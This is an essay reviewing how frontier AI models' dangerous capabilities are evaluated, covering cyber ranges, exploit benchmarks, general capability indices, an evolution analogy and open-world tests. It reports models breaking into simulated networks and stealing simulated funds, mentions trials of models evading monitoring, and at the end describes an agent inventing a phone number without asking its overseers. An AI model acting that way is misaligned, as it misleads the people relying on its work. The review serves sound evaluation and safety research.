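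The Decoder lists AISI's scores on the expert-level challenges as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The two highest scorers were also the first two models to complete The Last Ones, so the separate tests did rank the models sensibly. Ten attempts per model are too few to say much more.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, also uses both kinds of test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once. On longer scenarios, the model's average success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between the single-task and scenario results comes from the scoring, because a single task counts as solved after any success, while the scenario result is an average.

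Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence, so tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. The observation fits AISI's results, but the conclusion seems backward. If a model can do each task but can't combine them, tests of single tasks make it look more dangerous than it is. These tests underestimate the risk when they cover only the easy tasks, or when evaluators treat mediocre scores as proof that the model can't do the whole sequence, as the company with the office assistant did.

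### From a flaw to a working attack

Older tests of exploit development, the work of turning a software flaw into an attack, had this second problem because they usually required a model only to show that a flaw existed. ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues used in May 2026, also tests whether a model can complete the attack. It divides the work into 16 abilities that a computer can check, and tests for them on 41 flaws, since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code.

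Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41, and no other model did so under the same conditions, though one managed two with its own special software. A test that stopped at triggering the flaw would have shown little difference between Mythos Preview and much weaker models. With phage lambda, by contrast, a test of only the final ability would have missed the progress toward it.

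A second set of tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks with a two-hour limit. Each gives the model a particular flaw to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when attacks through other flaws are included, so nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes and more than half of Opus 4.6's did not use the intended flaw.

Cheng and colleagues also ran SCONE-bench, which measures how much simulated money a model can steal from 12 flawed financial programs in eight attempts at each. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only model to steal from all 12.

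These figures are for one model at a time, but several models, or a model and its tools, can together do what none of them does alone. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress.

### A network with no planted way in

The builders of The Last Ones planted a route through the simulation, so they knew it in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger defenses and no planted route. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The simulation had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive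 had expected it to last much longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the goal was narrow. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. So the results don't show that the models could break into a large company with an alert security team.

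They do show that measured progress depends heavily on which whole task is chosen. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent on Irregular's scenarios and from zero to 100 percent on Zero Energy. On Irregular's tests on real software, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of the "Medium" challenges, 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The labels people gave these challenges evidently did not match how difficult they were for the model. If results on one whole task predict results on another in the same field so unreliably, tests of separate skills are unlikely to predict either precisely.

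### Someone still has to choose the task

Whole-task tests avoid most of the difficulties with counting and multiplying because, as with the mock firm, the model can use any combination of skills to reach the result. Testers don't have to list the 230,300 sets of four skills or assume that the steps are independent. The ExploitGym figures are good evidence that this works, since Mythos Preview's extra 69 successes came from flaws that the tasks had not specified. In one ExploitBench attack, the model carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Testers who tried only the combinations that experts thought promising would have missed it.

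But whole tasks are expensive, so there are few of them. In May, AISI had only two simulations. They are still small compared with real operations, which can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

A failure on a whole task can be hard to interpret too. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a task about attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the result showed almost nothing about what it could do to the equipment. A separate test of that part would have been more informative. Counting completed steps helps, as it did with The Last Ones, but without a planted route there is no fixed list of steps to count, and a tester may see only failures until the model succeeds. It is probably best to use separate tests and step counts for early warning, and open-ended whole tasks for routes that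 nobody planned.

Neither kind of test shows whether a model can achieve a result that nobody thought to ask for. The goal in Zero Energy was to gain control of a company's research computers, so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't show whether the model could, for example, work out from the company's files which employees could be blackmailed.

Testers could perhaps draw the goals at random too, as Skill-Mix does with skills. Somebody would still have to write the list of goals, build a realistic setting for each, and decide what counts as success. Judging success is easy in computer security, where a program can check whether the model broke into the system, but it would be much harder for blackmail.

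## Could a few broad measures cover abilities that nobody tested?

Evaluators might not need to list every dangerous goal if a model's abilities tend to rise together, because high scores on ordinary tests are then a warning about abilities nobody thought to test, including blackmail. This is the strongest reply to the worry about unlisted abilities, because nobody has to think of each one in advance. Developers already act on it to some extent. For example, Anthropic assigns its stronger safeguards based on a model's general ability.

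A few broad measures can cover untested abilities only if abilities are strongly correlated across models. In the simulated metabolic networks, some abilities were more closely correlated than others. Networks that could live on glucose could nearly always live on fructose, but seldom on malate.

### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The simplest version assumes one hidden quantity, the general factor, and writes each test score as

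score = loading × factor + remainder.

The loading is a fixed number for each test that measures how closely the test follows the factor. The remainder is skill specific to that test plus luck. If the scores and the factor both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains. For a test with a loading of 0.8, that share is 64 percent. Two tests correlate only through the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Nobody observes the factor directly, so researchers look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations they measured, and add a second or third factor if one isn't enough.

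Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this to 29 early language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A single factor would produce that average if every task had a loading of 0.75, but three factors fitted better. They corresponded roughly to comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text, and together explained 82 percent of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50), so abilities don't always rise together when a developer improves a model.

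The sample was small, many of the models were different sizes of the same system, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards. A model's scores on the three factors also revealed little about its score on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which had a loading of only 0.46 on reasoning and almost none on the other two factors. The weak relationship may only mean that such early models were mostly guessing.

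*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) tried to predict performance on new tasks. It assumed that a few numbers extracted from standard benchmarks summarize a model's abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) compared both approaches on a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor seems to be mostly a proxy for model size. Ruan and colleagues' method also fitted the included benchmarks too closely because it doesn't account for measurement error. Kearns's model, which predicts abilities from size and then allows for error in the scores, was better at predicting benchmarks left out of the analysis.

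The finding about size weakens the reply. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children of all ages because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height barely predicts vocabulary. Similarly, abilities that correlate across small and large models may correlate less among the few largest, which are the models evaluators worry about most.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

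*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that models can still be compared after individual benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed for examining people. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* with probability

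1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

A model with an ability of 0 solves 50 percent of tasks of difficulty 0 and 5 percent of tasks of difficulty 3. A model with an ability of 2 solves 88 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second. If enough models are tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, researchers can work out from the scores how much harder the new one is. Later models can then be tested on only the new benchmark and still get a score on the same scale.

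Epoch AI reports an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation between a benchmark and the index has a median of 0.90 and ranges from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures seem to support the reply, but including a benchmark in the index raises its correlation with the index. An untested ability isn't included, so its correlation wouldn't be raised in this way. The estimates also come from relatively few models.

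Anthropic has built an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the company used this version in assessing Claude Mythos Preview. Its scores are not comparable with those on Epoch's version.

A single score doesn't show which abilities raised it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 rubrics to describe what each task demands. In *Scales++* (2025), which borrows the method, a language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other minds. A tested model's past results then give the level it can handle on each scale. A second program uses the ratings to predict whether that model will succeed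 at a task it has never attempted, even one from a new benchmark.

This is more useful for unlisted abilities than a general score, since evaluators could estimate a model's chance of succeeding at blackmail without building a test for it. But somebody would still have to think of blackmail and describe the task. The scales must also cover the abilities the task needs. *Scales++* lists 16 scales, and none concerns producing an image, so the ratings could easily miss what makes a letterhead hard to forge. Forecasts have a similar limitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some first predict a general score, but all six end by predicting a score on an existing benchmark.

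### Equal loss, unequal ability

A model's loss in predicting text is a broad measure that needs no list of tasks, and Du, Zeng and colleagues found that it tracked performance on other tasks. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss (the loss before reinforcement learning) and other measurements. Each developer would cross a limit only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

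Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with abilities measured on Anthropic's internal index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
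|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning brought large gains with almost no change in pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart had said the same of evaluations in general.

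Kaplan proposes three measures instead of a limit on loss. They are an index of the finished model's abilities, trials in which models try to evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Only the index is general, since the other two concern dangers Kaplan already had in mind, mainly AI improving itself without human oversight.

### How far an untested ability can stray

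Apart from loss, all these measures summarize tests that somebody chose to include. Factor analysis can't estimate the loading of a test that wasn't included, so any figure for an untested ability is a guess. Suppose the ability has a correlation of 0.8 with the general score, which is a favorable guess. The part of the ability that the score doesn't predict then has a standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, times the ability's own. To exceed its prediction by one full standard deviation, the ability must be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, standard deviations above average on the unpredicted part. If that part follows a bell curve, about 5 percent of such abilities do this.

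That is reassuring for one ability but much less so for many. Among twenty independent abilities, the chance that at least one exceeds its prediction by that much is 1 − (1 − 0.0478)²⁰, or about 62 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and the median correlation that Epoch AI found between a benchmark and its index.

| Correlation with the general score | One ability exceeds its prediction by a full standard deviation | At least one of twenty does |
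|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 13% | 94% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 20% |

Most of these surprises would be harmless, such as unexpected skill at crosswords. The number of untested abilities that could do serious harm is unknown, and twenty is only an illustration. These abilities also may not be independent. If a developer trains heavily on one kind of task, several related abilities could all exceed what the general score predicts. At a given correlation, surprises would then be rarer but would come in groups.

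### Easy questions for strong models

The strongest current models still have uneven abilities. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 20 narrow skills and come in families of four: an original and three variants that change names or layout but need the same skill. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people answered the original correctly.

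The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also had each model answer every question six times, then estimated its chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. That chance averaged 85.8 percent for the five best models and ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent across all 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. Much of the difference arises because small error rates compound over 16 answers, as they do over twenty steps of a task.

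The pattern of errors is a more serious problem for a general score. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Across 19 skills, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. The comparison is rough, because the people also answered many questions that the team later dropped. Still, an evaluator who guesses a model's untested abilities from the abilities that usually occur together in people will often be wrong.

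Success on one question only weakly predicted success on even nearly identical ones. For the 12 best models, the chance of getting a whole family of such questions right was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than if failures had been independent. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure from 55.1 to 97.5 percent for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent for vision.

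Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had failed, so their results exaggerate how uneven models are on everyday tasks. They also found surprising weaknesses, whereas evaluators worry about surprising strengths. But a weakness in one area can hide a strength in another. For example, averaging a poor vision score with an excellent programming score understates the model's programming ability.

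Some evidence indicates which abilities are likely to exceed what broad measures predict. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested skills needed for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also becoming harder to measure. The models were stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so an unlisted ability seems more likely to exceed its prediction if it resembles hacking than if it resembles blackmail.

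### What a single score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators assume a theory of how abilities produce results whenever they score a model, and that they should state it. Evaluators who use an average assume that all questions are equally informative and all errors are random. Under item response theory, two models with the same average can get different ability scores because they failed different questions. A third theory describes a model by the skills it has mastered, and specifies whether a task needs all of the relevant skills or any one of them.

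The choice can greatly change a prediction. Suppose a model has mastered two of the three skills in the invoice fraud, and that models succeed 90 percent of the time when they have everything they need and 5 percent of the time, by luck, when they don't. This model's chance of success is 5 percent if the fraud requires all three skills and 90 percent if any one of them is enough, even though its general score is the same in both cases.

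Jo and Wilson consider no theory strictly better than the others, and offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators can record and justify their choice of theory. They warn that AI models violate an assumption common to all these theories, because the models' errors depend systematically on wording and settings, as with the variant that 15 of 18 models failed. Stating the theory would make a developer's claims about untested abilities easier to criticize, but evaluators would still need to know the routes to the harm to decide between 5 and 90 percent.

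### Caution without a named danger

A general score can still justify caution before anyone knows what the danger is. Suppose an untested ability again has a correlation of 0.8 with the general score, and becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above today's average model.

| Model's general score | Chance that one untested ability is dangerous | Chance that at least one of twenty is |
|---|---|---|
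| Average | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| One standard deviation above average | 2.3% | 37% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 25% | 99.7% |

On these assumptions, developers could reasonably worry little about untested abilities in an average model, but they should assume that a very strong model has at least one that would worry them. In the middle row, no single untested ability is likely to be dangerous, but the chance that at least one is dangerous would be too high to ignore.

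The assumptions also determine what score should set off the alarm, and for an unlisted ability nobody knows either the correlation or the dangerous level. A developer could choose a low score to be safe, but general scores keep rising, so before long every new model would set off the alarm. The alarm also doesn't help a developer choose a safeguard, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does nothing against blackmail. A developer can still respond to the alarm by releasing the model to fewer people at first and spending more on finding out what else it can do.

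## How far does the comparison between evolution and AI training hold?

Nobody knows how closely an AI model's untested abilities correlate with its general score, but biologists have measured how abilities correlate with each other in simulated networks and living bacteria. Their results apply to AI models only if training resembles evolution in the respects that produced those results. The comparison pairs natural selection with the training objective, a trait with a learned ability, a new environment with a new deployment, and a lineage's success with a model's effect on the world.

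### Selection and the training objective

Natural selection and training both keep whatever improves some measure of success and ignore whatever doesn't affect it, so other abilities can develop unnoticed. But natural selection can only act on variants that happen to exist, while gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how every parameter in a model should change to improve the score. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), gradient descent can't add anything new without disturbing some of what the network has already learned, whereas organisms can vary one part at a time.

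The measures of success differ too. Natural selection acts on what really happens to an organism, and training acts on a score that developers chose. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model what follows when the score is wrong. In each generation, chance decides which of two actions lets individuals reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation falls by

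*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose *p* is 0.6, but an AI agent improves itself using an evaluator that wrongly treats 0.5 as ideal. The agent settles at 0.5 and falls behind by about 2 percent per generation. Trying more variants only gets it to 0.5 sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because a rival lineage with the right behavior outgrows the agent's. Training doesn't correct the error unless someone measures results outside the test.

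The score also doesn't fully determine what a model learns. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines why language models can improve even when training rewards their answers at random. Two versions of one model, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, learned differently. The second version had already seen only about 0.1 percent more text than the first, though from a more carefully chosen collection. Similarly, early and late samples of Lenski's frozen bacteria responded differently to the same conditions.

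### Traits, surroundings and success

Organisms and models both put existing structures to new uses. *Use and usability* (2026) compares networks that developers retrain for a new task to a brain region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now helps people read. But a feather is a separate part that takes energy to grow and that a bird has all the time, whereas a model's abilities share the same parameters, and some appear only when a prompt elicits them. A developer can also copy everything a model has learned, while most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

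A new deployment can make an existing ability matter, as the spread of seagrasses did for lucinid clams. But people connect models to mailboxes because they hope to find a new use, whereas seagrasses did not spread in order to help clams. If one conversation in ten million would reveal a particular use, a service with a million conversations a day would reach it in about ten days on average. Deliberate search should therefore make the delays far shorter than in the fossil record, for criminals as well as developers.

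The last pair is the weakest match. Much of the research on key innovations counts species, which measures neither power nor harm. The human genus scores low on that measure because it has only one living species. In AI, the closest equivalent to a lineage's success is probably how widely people adopt a model and build on it, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes to economic and institutional pressures. But adoption is a poor measure of harm, because a popular model may do none and a single use by one attacker may do a great deal. Weed screening is a better parallel, because it tries to predict which plants will spread and cause harm.

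### What evaluators have that biologists lack

A serious objection to the comparison is that language models learn mostly from what people have written, so most of their abilities should fall in fields that people already know. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) raises the possibility that training on more text fills out the many ways people have reasoned about the world. An evaluator can start from a list of human occupations and crimes, whereas nobody had a catalog of possible uses for feathers. Forgery, blackmail and hacking are all old crimes, and most of the surprises from AI models so far have been in how well they perform familiar skills.

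However, a familiar skill can become a new kind of advantage if it takes little enough effort or gets good enough. A detective could always try to identify one anonymous author, but not thousands at a time. Models can also go beyond what people have written. Lo and Zhao describe a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a computer-checkable form and verifying it. Nobody had written down that solution before, although mathematics is one of the first fields people test. A list of human fields is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but it is a poor guide to how much a model can do in each field.

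Developers can also test and alter a model in ways that biologists can't with a wild species. They can run a thousand copies in different settings, inspect the internal states of each, and retrain the model if they dislike what they find. As with Lenski's frozen bacteria, this helps more when the ability is already known. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can also copy and retrain it, including to make it more dangerous.

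### Was every adaptation once an exaptation?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the vocabulary of exaptation was confused. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he argued that "every adaptation is one sort of exaptation or the other". No function lasts forever, so any trait, traced back far enough, comes from a structure that did something else or nothing at all. Gould and Vrba wanted "exaptation" to replace "preadaptation", which suggests that early feathers were somehow preparing for flight. Dennett agreed that "preadaptation" was a terrible word, but the biologists who used it had always denied that evolution plans ahead, so he thought the new term corrected a mistake they weren't making.

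*The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020) argues that biologists can test whether a trait is an exaptation. One of its examples is the gene OSTN, which is active in the bones and muscles of mice but also in the neurons of primates, where it affects the shape of the branches that receive signals. Another is the giraffe's neck, which has seven vertebrae, like that of almost every other mammal. Its length is an adaptation, but the number of bones probably reflects a constraint that early mammals already had.

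These examples show that biologists can often find out whether a structure came before a particular use. Dennett never denied that, so the examples don't refute the argument that the label is trivial. The two positions are compatible because a trait is an exaptation only relative to a use and a starting point. Feathers are an exaptation for flight if the account starts with warm dinosaurs that couldn't fly. If it starts with early birds, later changes that improved the feathers for flight are adaptations. The objection doesn't apply to Barve and Wagner's simulations, because they fixed both the first food and the possible new ones.

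A language model's original function is harder to choose. If GPT-3's was to predict text, then translation, arithmetic and programming were all exaptations, and the term doesn't distinguish between them. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change, as when a wallpaper cleaner became the toy Play-Doh. Companies train models further to answer questions and give advice, so these could count as functions too, which would make answering questions an adaptation. But if a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks, few of its abilities are clearly exaptations.

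Training a model to predict text also rewards other abilities. A model that can add will be better at predicting a page of sums, so training rewards addition a little. Similarly, captions often name the place in a photograph, so CLIP's training probably rewarded recognizing places, although OpenAI did not set out to teach this. It is more useful to ask whether the training score ever depended on an ability than what the model was originally for. If it did, the ability is more likely to be strong, and a developer might find signs of it in the training data.

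### Pope and Mowshowitz on human history

The best-known dispute about the comparison concerns sudden jumps in capability. Some AI researchers predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems quickly become capable in many fields at once and the methods that kept them safe stop working. They point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans advanced so quickly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

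Pope's explanation is that brains learn much faster than species evolve, but for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost at death. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture then let people pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, instead of running millions of short ones and deleting the results, so they have no similar loss of learning to recover. In later comments, Pope adds that training can use a model's inner workings to adjust it, which gives developers more control even if they don't understand how the model works.

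Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. In Pope's analogy, evolution is like a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers can learn nothing from those explosions. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Mowshowitz also considers AI research by AI very similar to human culture, since in both cases learners improve the training of later learners. The main argument is that everyone would have been reassured if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic success, so the actual history counts as evidence.

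Pope replied in terms of probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that powerful learning processes generally produce sudden jumps. The human jump multiplies the odds of *G* by

P(jump | *G*) / P(jump | not *G*).

Pope thinks both probabilities are close to 1, because culture would have caused the jump anyway. If so, the jump hardly changes the odds of *G*. Suppose someone gives *G* a 20 percent chance, and thinks a human jump was certain if *G* is true and 90 percent likely if it is false. The jump then raises *G* only to about 22 percent, although its absence would have ruled *G* out. If the 90 percent were 50 percent, *G* would rise to 33 percent. Mowshowitz is therefore right that human history is some evidence. Pope may be right that it is very weak, but that depends on how confident one is that culture alone explains the jump. There is some reason for doubt, because many animals pass on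 more than genes, for example by teaching their young or building dams that outlast them, yet only humans made such a jump.

Pope's argument about breadth matters more for unlisted abilities. Pope argues that humans became good at so many things because culture kept widening what they could learn from, and sees no reason to expect AI's abilities to broaden suddenly without wider training data. If Pope is right, evaluators could get useful hints from what a developer has added to the data. Mowshowitz answers that humans repeatedly used new abilities to overcome whatever was holding them back, and that AI could do the same. Claude Mythos Preview may be a partial exception to Pope's view, if general training in programming made it an expert hacker.

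Pope's method is sound, even if the conclusion goes too far. Before applying a biological result to AI, we should ask what caused it and whether the same cause is present in AI.

### Does anyone measure exaptation in AI models?

The comparison predates current AI models. *A Quantum Model of Exaptation* (2013) named transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one problem to help with another, as AI's counterpart to exaptation. Much of the recent writing uses evolution only as an analogy. *There are futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see* (2026) argues that the field's reliance on benchmarks "taxes exaptation", but it applies the term to research ideas that look weak now and might prove decisive later, not to model abilities. An essay by van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describes training as extremely fast evolution in an environment of text, but does not count language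 models' by-products. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* says that its mathematics works independently of the evolutionary metaphor. If so, the metaphor adds nothing to its predictions.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) measures exaptation in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model that Bektursun describes as trained only on text. These layers contain 192 attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier pieces of the input to use. Bektursun first scored each head on how strongly it linked matching words in 95 English sentences. Bektursun then kept the layers unchanged, trained a small interface around them for tasks such as copying strings of bits, and switched off one head at a time. A head counted as exapted if it was among the top 38 for matching words and among the two most important for a task without language.

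Four heads qualified. The chance that four random heads would all be in the top 38 is

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.0013.

That figure leaves out a fifth head that was important for one of the tasks but ranked only 114th for matching words. Including it raises the probability of getting such a good result by chance to 0.006. Allowing instead for other measures and cutoffs Bektursun could have chosen raises the original figure to 0.013. This is fairly good evidence of an overlap, but it comes from only one model and a few heads.

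Bektursun then used a single layer to control a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. It succeeded 60 percent of the time on average with Gemma's trained parameters and about 1 percent with random ones, although one of the three training runs with Gemma's parameters failed completely. In one trained system, switching off one of the four heads cut success from 63 to 10 percent, while switching off a comparison head cut it only to 47 percent, but the difference was smaller over five runs. Three other heads in the layer mattered even more, and heads that were better at matching words tended to matter less. Training on text seems to have produced something useful for moving cubes, but the study doesn't show that word matching was what carried over.

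Bektursun trained a new interface for each task, so the experiment is more like selecting bacteria directly for citrate use than counting the abilities they already have. It also doesn't estimate how common by-products are, which would require a method closer to Barve and Wagner's, applied to a large set of models.

### Which lessons carry over?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to examine which features of brains are general solutions and which are accidents of biology. All vertebrate brains have two hemispheres, but that alone doesn't show that intelligence needs them. Image networks that learn to recognize both faces and objects develop a separate subnetwork for each without being designed to, so specialization is more likely to be a general solution. The biological lessons about new advantages can similarly be sorted into those that are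 general and those that are specific to biology.

| Lesson from biology | What it rests on | Does it apply to AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores don't determine a combined result | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Failing at one ability may reveal little about a related one | Probability | Yes |
| Most alarms are false when the danger is rare enough | Probability | Yes |
| The starting state affects what later selection brings out | Dependence on history | Yes, as with random rewards |
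| Selection for one ability often brings others | Shared parts | Probably, at an unknown rate |
| 96 percent of simulated glucose networks can use another food | The chemistry of metabolism | Not as a number |
| Unused abilities can decay | Mutation | Not in a stored model, but further training can damage them |
| A new trait may matter only millions of years later | Slow changes in surroundings | The delay should be much shorter |
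| Some traits raise the rate at which species form | Reproduction and extinction | No |

The lesson about by-products matters most to evaluators but is the hardest to classify. Language models use many of the same parameters for different tasks, much as metabolic networks use the same core reactions for different foods, so the same cause of by-products seems to be present. But when abilities share parameters, improving one can weaken another. For example, early models that learned to follow instructions became worse at predicting text. Most such conflicts were absent from the metabolic simulations because adding a reaction never removed an ability.

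## Which methods find abilities that are not on a list, and how well do they work?

Barve and Wagner could count by-products because they already had a list of 50 foods. To find unlisted abilities in an AI model, evaluators need a way to discover them before anyone has named them. More effort would fill some of the gaps in existing lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. But even a careful list would have gaps, so evaluators also have to search without one.

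### Long tasks in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends giving an agent a long, messy task in the real world and studying closely what it does. Five dimensions distinguish this kind of evaluation from a benchmark:

- openness: whether the agent deals with real users, services or platforms
- complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another
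- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to examine each one closely
- human intervention: whether people may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question
- method of evaluation: whether people judge the agent mainly by reading the record of its actions, not by a single score

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The agents worked in a closed environment, but this still counts as an open-world evaluation because it was one long task that people followed in detail.

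The same researchers run a project called CRUX that regularly carries out such evaluations. In its first experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The researchers already knew that agents could program, but wanted to see whether one could also obtain certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

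People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for development and submission, and almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Preparing the computer and accounts took another eight hours of work and $50, which a spammer would have to spend only once. The researchers therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

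The record of the run also showed two small, unexpected behaviors that nobody had set out to test. A fixed test with a pass-or-fail score would have missed both. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it. It may have done this partly because the researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help. During the long wait, the agent handed the status checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour, although nobody had told it to save money.

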